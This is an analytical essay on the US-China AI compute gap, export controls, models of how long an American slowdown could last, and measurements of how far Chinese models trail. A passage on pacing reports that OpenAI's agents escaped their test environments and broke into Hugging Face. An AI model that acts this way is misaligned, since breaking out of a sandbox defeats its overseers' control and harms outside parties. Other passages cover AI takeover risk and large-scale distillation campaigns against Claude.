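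The method is convincing evidence that a large trade exists, but less convincing about its total size. At about $400,000 each, $11 billion buys some 27,000 servers. An AI server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips draws around 15 kilowatts, so that many would use about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts has to come from earlier years and from routes missing from the published figures, and outsiders must trust the firm's private data for those. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest route runs through the United States, which re-exports many of the chips.

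Criminal cases support the general picture. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Officials had stalled on Megaspeed for months, Rhodium Group notes, and a control that existed only on paper did little in that time.

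### Renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule

Toner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Chinese groups could legally rent the best American chips. Chinese groups were still renting them three years later, because US law governed the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not have imported.

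ByteDance has also rented compute in Europe. Its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway through the British company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The chips are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s, well under 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese supply. But the case shows why rented compute is hard to count. Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance.

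The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in the summer of 2026 drew attention to the gap in the law. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The administration then acted without Congress. BIS (2026) announced a new rule on 15 November and said that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

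The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would total about six times the threshold.

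Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. To stop chips from going missing in transit, the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to buyers headquartered in America. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

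Signs of an effect appeared within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects.

The rule still leaves gaps. It applies to exporters who know how a buyer will use the chips, and Nscale's filings suggest that a Chinese customer can easily remain hidden. A Chinese company could also rent from many small, separate data centres and stay below the limit at each, which would be awkward for a large training run but good enough for serving users. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details. A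 later administration could also repeal the rule far more easily than an act of Congress.

Where the rule on rented compute works, it can reduce the compute China already uses, because Chinese customers lose access to the chips as soon as the provider ends the contract. A crackdown on smuggling only slows the growth of China's compute, because chips already smuggled in keep running whatever the US does.

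### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group has calculated how much US policy could change the gap in computing power. In its first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. The figures are ratios of the compute installed in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms.

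| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese chipmaking stays weak, because China then has nothing to replace the foreign chips it loses. In that case, enforcement raises the American advantage in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times. If Chinese factories do well, it raises the advantage from 3 times to 5 times.

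Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to supply itself, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips. If they are completely right, strict enforcement produces strong Chinese chipmaking and a transactional approach prevents it. On Rhodium Group's numbers, the gap in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy, but strict enforcement would give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. The controls would look worse over a longer period, since by 2030 China would have a thriving chip industry that it would otherwise have lacked.

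Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios. Fear of Chinese retaliation pushes the White House toward one scenario, and the changing influence of its technology advisers can push it toward either. The events of 2025 and 2026 make this forecast easy to believe.

### How much the shortage can support

Strong evidence indicates that the United States has several times as much compute as China. Analysts using very different methods agree on this, as do people who disagree about policy. Even a ratio of about 4 to 1, the bottom of the plausible range, would seriously handicap Chinese developers. The dispute over whether the ratio is 6 to 1 or 10 to 1 matters little for a slowdown of a few weeks.

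The case for a longer slowdown depends on how the ratio changes in the meantime. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage, and Parrack's case for pacing relies on a ninefold one. Rhodium Group's range for 2030 is 3 to 17, and most of that spread depends on decisions that Washington and Beijing have not yet made. Defending a two-year slowdown with today's ratio assumes that export controls will hold for the next two years, although they changed direction twice in the past two. Parrack acknowledges this problem and examines what would happen if the United States slowed down and the controls failed.

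Someone who would drop the controls, for example because of their effect on relations with Beijing, therefore needs an argument other than the shortage for thinking that a slowdown would be safe. Without the controls, China would still have less money and weaker chip factories, but it could buy or rent the chips it lacks while American research ran below full speed.

Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China, but that its frontier laboratories are only six to nine months ahead. If China is less than a year behind despite so large a shortage, compute cannot be the only thing that determines the gap.

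## How long could the US slow down before China caught up?

How long China would take to catch up depends on the size of the American lead and how fast each country moves during the slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads by seven months, American developers drop to half speed, and Chinese developers keep making one month of progress per month. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. If China also slows to three-quarters of its normal speed because it has fewer new American models to copy, the lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and lasts 28 months.

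China catches up after *L* ÷ (*c* − *s*) months, where *L* is the US lead in months, *c* is China's speed and *s* is America's. If American developers still move at least as fast as Chinese ones, China never catches up. The table shows how many months a seven-month lead would last. Seven months is within the six-to-nine-month range Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency.

| American speed | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
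|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Half speed | 14 | 28 | never |
| 80 per cent | 35 | never | never |

The answer depends most on China's speed. In the 28-month case, a 10% error in the estimated lead changes the answer to 25 or 31 months, while a 10% error in China's estimated speed changes it to 22 or 40 months. The effect of China's speed is larger because the answer depends on a small difference between two speeds.

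China's speed during an American slowdown is also the hardest input to estimate. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, argues that if Chinese models improve by borrowing from American ones, slowing American research might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation and calls for testing it by measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public abilities of American models.

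The lead could also change. Anthropic argues that the US government could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. With that lead, the US could move at half speed for two to four years before China, moving at full speed, caught up.

A sensible government would plan to return to full speed before China caught up. If it feared that the true lead was only six months and wanted to keep three in reserve, it could spend only six months at half speed, instead of 14.

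### Ordinary safety rules

Most rules American legislators have considered would delay US developers far less than any slowdown in the table. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These measures focus on making the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons.

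Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would spend $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the expected cost of training GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expects safety campaigners to seek next. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then fall to about 9.8-fold.

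Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. On that scale, a 2 per cent cost amounts to three to six days. If he has underestimated the cost by a factor of ten, it amounts to one or two months.

His calculation does not cover a substantial slowdown of American AI. He concedes that Chinese competition would be a relevant objection to rules that caused one, especially once China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s. Because the method measures a rule's burden in compute, it would also miss some rules that cause long delays. A law that held back every new model for six months might add almost nothing to the cost of training but still use up most of the US lead.

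### Matching China with part of the compute

Parrack assumes that a slowdown would be wise on safety grounds and asks whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute over a Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because laboratories cannot divide research perfectly into parallel tasks. These figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast.

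The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with about 29 per cent of the compute it would use at full speed, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also suggests that the American laboratory use twice as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory. That would take 57 per cent of its research compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast, so Parrack expects the lead to grow.

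The American lead would grow only if Chinese laboratories relied entirely on their own research. If they did, the lead should already be growing by more than five months a year, yet Chinese developers remain only months behind. The obvious explanation is copying. If a Chinese laboratory's own research produces 1 unit of progress a month and an American laboratory's full-speed research produces 1.9, copying has to supply the other 0.9 for the gap to stay constant.

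If copying contributes in proportion to the gap, an American laboratory that slowed to 1.4 would see the gap shrink to a little under half its present size, at which point copying would contribute only 0.4. If the laboratory slowed enough to match Chinese research, the gap would shrink towards zero. Parrack's plan could still keep the United States ahead, but by a smaller margin than today.

Parrack also argues that pacing may slow development little or not at all, because failures cause delays too. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. That summer, its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

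A slightly slower pace could make up for the lost time by preventing failures. A laboratory working at 90 per cent of full speed loses about five weeks of progress in a year, which it would recover if the slower pace prevented five weeks of stoppages. At half speed it loses six months, and it is hard to believe that the slower pace would prevent that much disruption. The evidence comes mainly from one company, whose failures may have had causes that a slower pace would not remove.

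If American and Chinese models became equally good, the US advantage in running them could exceed its ninefold advantage in total compute. If China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American laboratories each spent half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. This is a good reason not to treat parity in models as defeat, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if China's models became better.

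### Pooling, failed controls and accidents

One of Parrack's three objections to this case for pacing is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. The ratio of 3.5 compares single laboratories, so China could lower it without acquiring more chips. If China's leading laboratory has half of the country's compute, combining all of it in one project would cut the ratio to 1.75. If that laboratory has only 29 per cent, pooling would eliminate the American laboratory's advantage.

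CSIS also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew towards 500,000. Keeping up would become harder once a single model needed millions.

Parrack says that each leading American laboratory could use a small fraction of its compute to match a China that put half its compute into research. Assuming a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as the top Chinese one, that fraction would be 29 per cent if the Chinese laboratory has half of China's compute, and 48 per cent if it has 30 per cent of China's compute. A leading American laboratory could use that much, but would have much less left for safety. Pooling compute would also be awkward for China, because Beijing would have to take chips from companies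 that need them to serve customers, and many of the best chips are in rented data centres abroad.

Export controls might also fail during a slowdown, and a slowdown that would be comfortable under strict enforcement could then be reckless. If the ratio between laboratories changes in step with the national ratios in Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.2 times in the worst scenario, where the national ratio drops from 7 in 2027 to 3 by 2030. The advantage would rise to about 2.7 times under strict enforcement, where the national ratio goes from 6 to 12 in 2027.

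Smuggled, rented and licensed American chips are a greater threat to a short slowdown than chips China makes itself. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Robust enforcement could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two starting in 2027 would end before either date.

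The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works only if American officials notice the danger early enough, because a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model private for months, and American companies would need time to move chips and staff back to research.

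Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind the US, but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms.

### How copying stretches the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a mathematical model that shows how a six-month lead could last a year. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a follower's monthly progress into its own research, *a*, and copying, δ*G*. Here *G* is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops and research speed stays constant, the follower catches up after

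(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

Copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it contributes a lot at first and very little near the end. The follower has to cover the last stretch almost entirely through its own research, and will do so more slowly the more it has relied on copying.

In the full model, compute doubles every six months and research becomes more productive as AI improves. The table shows how long a follower that starts six months behind would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped. "Own research" is the follower's research relative to the leader's at full speed, when both have equally capable models. In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing.

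| Share of the follower's initial progress from copying | Own research relative to the leader's | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% (equal compute) | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The 12.0 months in the first row are an assumption. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would make both true. The model is therefore not evidence that China would need a year. Under the model, anyone who accepts that estimate also has to believe that copying would supply about four-fifths of Chinese progress, and that China's own research would be as slow as if it had 1.7 per cent of America's compute.

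Parrack's figures suggest that Chinese research is much stronger than Lifland and colleagues assume. If an American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, the Chinese laboratory works at 0.53 of the American speed, which falls between the rows for 7.6 and 6.0 months. The two most developed arguments that the US could slow down without losing its lead therefore disagree about how good Chinese developers are at original research. If Parrack is right about research speeds, a complete American halt would be safe for little more than half as long as Lifland and colleagues estimate.

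The 4.4 months in the last row is how long a rival with as much compute as the United States would take to catch up. China has less. Such a rival would need less than six months because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time. The figure is a reasonable guide to how quickly China could catch up if the chip controls failed completely.

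The same disagreement affects how slowly American developers could safely work. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed uses half its compute for research on stronger models. It could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and stay ahead indefinitely if China's own research is as weak as in the table's first row. With Parrack's figure for Chinese research, the minimum rises to about 14 per cent. At the minimum, the lead would shrink towards zero without disappearing, leaving hardly any time to respond to a surprise.

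This minimum is close to what some advocates now propose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that from January 2027 each company spend no more than 15 per cent of its compute on making models more capable. Independent auditors would check how the companies used their chips. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research before the cap. If that share is typical of a company working at full speed, the minimum for staying ahead would be about 18 per cent of compute, and the cap would eventually let China overtake.

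Larsen and Dean estimate that if the United States acted alone, the cap would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, the burst of rapid progress that might follow once AI does AI research. They call this delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

### Slowdowns that could raise the risk

A slowdown could also keep the United States ahead but leave the world less safe. Gan's scenario starts with AI that can do all machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Either country's systems could cause a catastrophe during that period. In the scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the United States stops for 12 months and moves the compute this frees into safety research, but only to 71 per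 cent if it gives that compute to customers. Most of the pause's benefit therefore comes from the extra safety research.

Two other policies increase worldwide risk if China is racing. The first caps monthly risk, so American developers slow down whenever their work becomes too dangerous. The second makes them do their research with an older model, so that the newest AI cannot help build its successor. If China is left out, the cap reduces the risk from American AI from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule reduces it to 68 per cent. With China racing, the cap raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 per cent.

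Both policies slow the United States most near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. China then nearly catches up, so two countries run very dangerous systems for longer. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows half as fast in China as in the United States at full speed. A limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly. If 5 per cent of American compute goes to capabilities research and 25 per cent to safety, the worldwide risk is 41 per cent.

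This contradicts Lifland and colleagues, who propose both of the policies that fail in Gan's model and regard a well-run risk ceiling as the ideal. They want to slow down late because the danger is greatest then and because more capable AI could do more of the safety research. That reasoning is sound if China is also restrained or far behind, but if China is racing six months behind, Gan's objection is hard to dismiss, because a late slowdown lets China catch up at the most dangerous stage.

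The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The 75 per cent risk from American AI comes from Lifland and colleagues, who made up the number to show how their proposal would work. Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the other's systems. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent in a race and 94 per cent with the 12-month American pause.

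If both countries agreed to pause, the gap in capability would stay fixed, but the longer the pause lasted, the faster China could close it by cheating. Gan assumes that data centres keep growing, so a secret programme started later would have more compute. On that assumption, China would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

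Inspectors would have to find a violation within that shrinking period, so monitoring would need to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring would cost each country more than the agreement was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. Gan chose the costs and the value of winning for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but the warning time would shorten in any pause during which compute kept growing.

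### Recursive self-improvement

Calculations in months become less reliable once recursive self-improvement begins, because each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. A month of work late in this process could bring more progress than a year of work today, so a country six months behind might have far weaker models than its rival.

Gan's model shows how large the effect could be. At full speed, the United States takes 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists, and it spends the first 15 covering half the distance. A rival that follows the same path six months later trails by about 6 per cent of the total distance when the United States starts and about 71 per cent when it finishes.

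A gap that large might have military consequences. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligent system could remove an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a state might still act rashly in a crisis if it feared losing its deterrent.

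The timing of a slowdown therefore matters as much as its length. Six months at half speed would shorten the US lead by three months whether the slowdown came before this acceleration or during it, but three months of progress would represent much more capability during the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues would begin aggressive pacing when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They also want most of the slowdown to come late in the process, when the United States would give up the most capability for each month of delay.

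Recursive self-improvement could also strengthen Parrack's argument. If AI does the research, chips replace researchers, so the country with more chips in effect has more researchers too. But a rival with better models could overcome that advantage. In Gan's model, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the process as at the beginning. A rival that was ahead by about 28 per cent of the total distance would do research as fast as a laboratory with 3.5 times its compute. Once a rival had such a lead, the United States might not be able to recover by speeding up again.

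Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate this sharply. Rhodium Group says that AI cannot yet build its successors without people but may be getting close. It leaves open whether that step would bring a decisive lead or only gradual gains. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but less certainty about how much faster AI would then improve. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period that Gan models range from 9 to 18 months. They also give a one-in-ten chance that the period will last much longer, at least 3.6 years in one forecast and 15.5 years in another.

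If progress is gradual, a country that loses the lead has time to regain it. In Gan's main case, the United States recovers even though progress accelerates rapidly. It pauses for the full 36 months while China secretly advances and overtakes it, then restarts and reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The United States can catch up because China has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and China's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as America's. If Chinese research is closer to half as fast, as Parrack's figures imply, the United States would be much less likely to recover from so long a pause.

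## Do Chinese developers lead or follow?

Estimates of how long the United States could slow down depend heavily on how good Chinese developers are at original research. Parrack's figures imply that a Chinese laboratory does research about half as fast as an American one, while the AI Futures Project's estimate implies closer to an eighth as fast. Nobody has measured research speed directly, but researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and estimates in November 2026 ranged from six to nine months. Chinese developers have stayed that close partly by copying, but they have also invented methods that American laboratories now use.

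### From years to months

In 2023 Toner and colleagues wrote that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Later measurements show much smaller gaps. According to Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

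Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so the index can compare AI models that took different tests. The gap is the number of months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. The largest gap was 14 months, so either the Chinese researchers who gave Toner and colleagues their estimate were too pessimistic or Chinese developers sped up soon afterwards.

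DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, measured by training date. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet that much earlier than DeepSeek trained V3, and Amodei thought Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, which suggests the gap was longer. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter export controls.

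Amodei also explained how R1 could follow OpenAI's o1 within four months. With o1, OpenAI had introduced a new stage of training, which uses problems with checkable answers to improve a model's reasoning. Companies were still spending little on this stage, so anyone with a good model to start from could make large gains cheaply. He expected catching up to become harder once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage.

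The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier when results were aggregated across its tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

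Other organisations report the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

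These percentages do not measure how many months one developer is behind another. A model that scores 96 per cent on a test makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 98, although they are only two points apart. Closing that gap could take a few weeks or more than a year.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights 11 days later. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less.

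In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag in several ways and got results ranging from about a month to almost a year.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, K3 against earlier American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Chinese trend against American trend | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's index, K3 against earlier American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
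| Epoch AI's index, Chinese trend against American trend | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, time for China to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and coding was one of K3's strengths. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range, including research-level mathematics, where K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch AI had not yet published an overall score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the results available the day after K3 was announced. That score is provisional, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026.

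The last row of the table is a forecast of how long Chinese developers would need to match a model Anthropic had already built, whereas the other rows show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match it between December 2026 and March 2027.

The forward-looking figure is more useful for planning a slowdown because it estimates how long China would take to reach the level at which American developers stopped. But scaling01 obtained it by extending past Chinese trends, and Chinese developers had new American models to learn from throughout that period. If they depend on those models, they would take longer than estimated after an American halt.

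The gap also widens between Chinese releases. K3 was about five months behind in July. If no stronger Chinese model had appeared by mid-November, the gap would have grown to about nine months because four more months had passed. Estimates made on the day of a major Chinese release therefore make the lead look unusually small.

That may partly explain why estimates of the gap were higher again by November. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, estimated six to nine months but did not say how he measured it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the upper end at nine months. Seven months is a reasonable central figure for late 2026 and matches Epoch AI's average for the three years to December 2025.

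### Why test results and real use differ

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyberattacks, biology or the handling of very long documents. Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions in popular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability.

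Government testers found a much larger gap in an area Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models finished in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20, and K3 achieved it on none.

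Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake. They would score almost the same on a one-step test. On a task with 100 steps, the first would succeed 37 per cent of the time and the second only 13 per cent.

*中美大模型2026年差距判断*, published in June 2026 on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, found the same pattern in ordinary use. It gave more weight to downloads, developers' experiences and business adoption than to benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had nearly caught up in short tasks and Chinese-language work, and were ahead in some uses of open-weight models, but lost track of information and made errors on long programming tasks. Huxiu estimated that Chinese developers would need one to two years to catch up on those tasks, and two to four years before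 companies worldwide relied on their models in the same way. It attributed part of the American advantage to products that let developers train models on real work.

Huxiu's estimates are judgements, and they predate K3. They still suggest that a seven-month gap on an index can coexist with a longer gap on long programming tasks, which make up most of AI research and so matter most for speeding it up. A customer who wants cheap translation, however, may notice no gap.

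Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its partners did. American companies may be further ahead than any index shows, though Chinese companies could have unreleased models too.

### How a follower keeps up

A lab with little compute can invent better methods, reproduce others' methods, or learn from other developers' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that only inventing better methods gives such a lab a chance of overtaking the leader. The other two mainly help it stay close, although staying close makes it easier to overtake later.

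Developers can reproduce methods by reading published papers, studying open models, or hiring people who have worked for a competitor. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps them a great deal. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

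A follower that learns about a new method still has to make it work and then train a model, which might take another three months. American companies can also copy Chinese ones, and they probably benefit more from hiring than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

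Distillation gives followers a larger advantage. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers and also use the stronger model to grade its model's work. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1. Another with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, because a very small model cannot learn everything the larger one can do.

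Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Abilities such as reasoning through long tasks also require a model to practise by trial and error, and the developer has to pay for that training itself. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and the savings it found varied greatly between benchmarks.

A thief could skip all this by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and running the model directly. Stolen weights would be especially valuable during a slowdown, because the model would stay close to the best in the world for longer. But the main accusations that American companies made against Chinese developers in February 2026 were about outputs, not stolen weights.

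### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, who spread the requests across many accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

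MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic reported that all three targeted Claude's abilities, including reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning for completed answers, which could serve as training data. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

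Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Its post does not include the underlying records or replies from the three accused companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek employees to a House committee, according to the online journal Just Security. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation and used the findings to argue for export controls, but its details are specific and fit what OpenAI reported.

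It is harder to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that 4 billion were enough to distil R1. So the campaigns were large enough to matter. Yet MiniMax made about four-fifths of the three companies' requests, while the Chinese models that stood out in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected, and some requests teach a model more than others, but volume alone clearly does not explain which companies did well.

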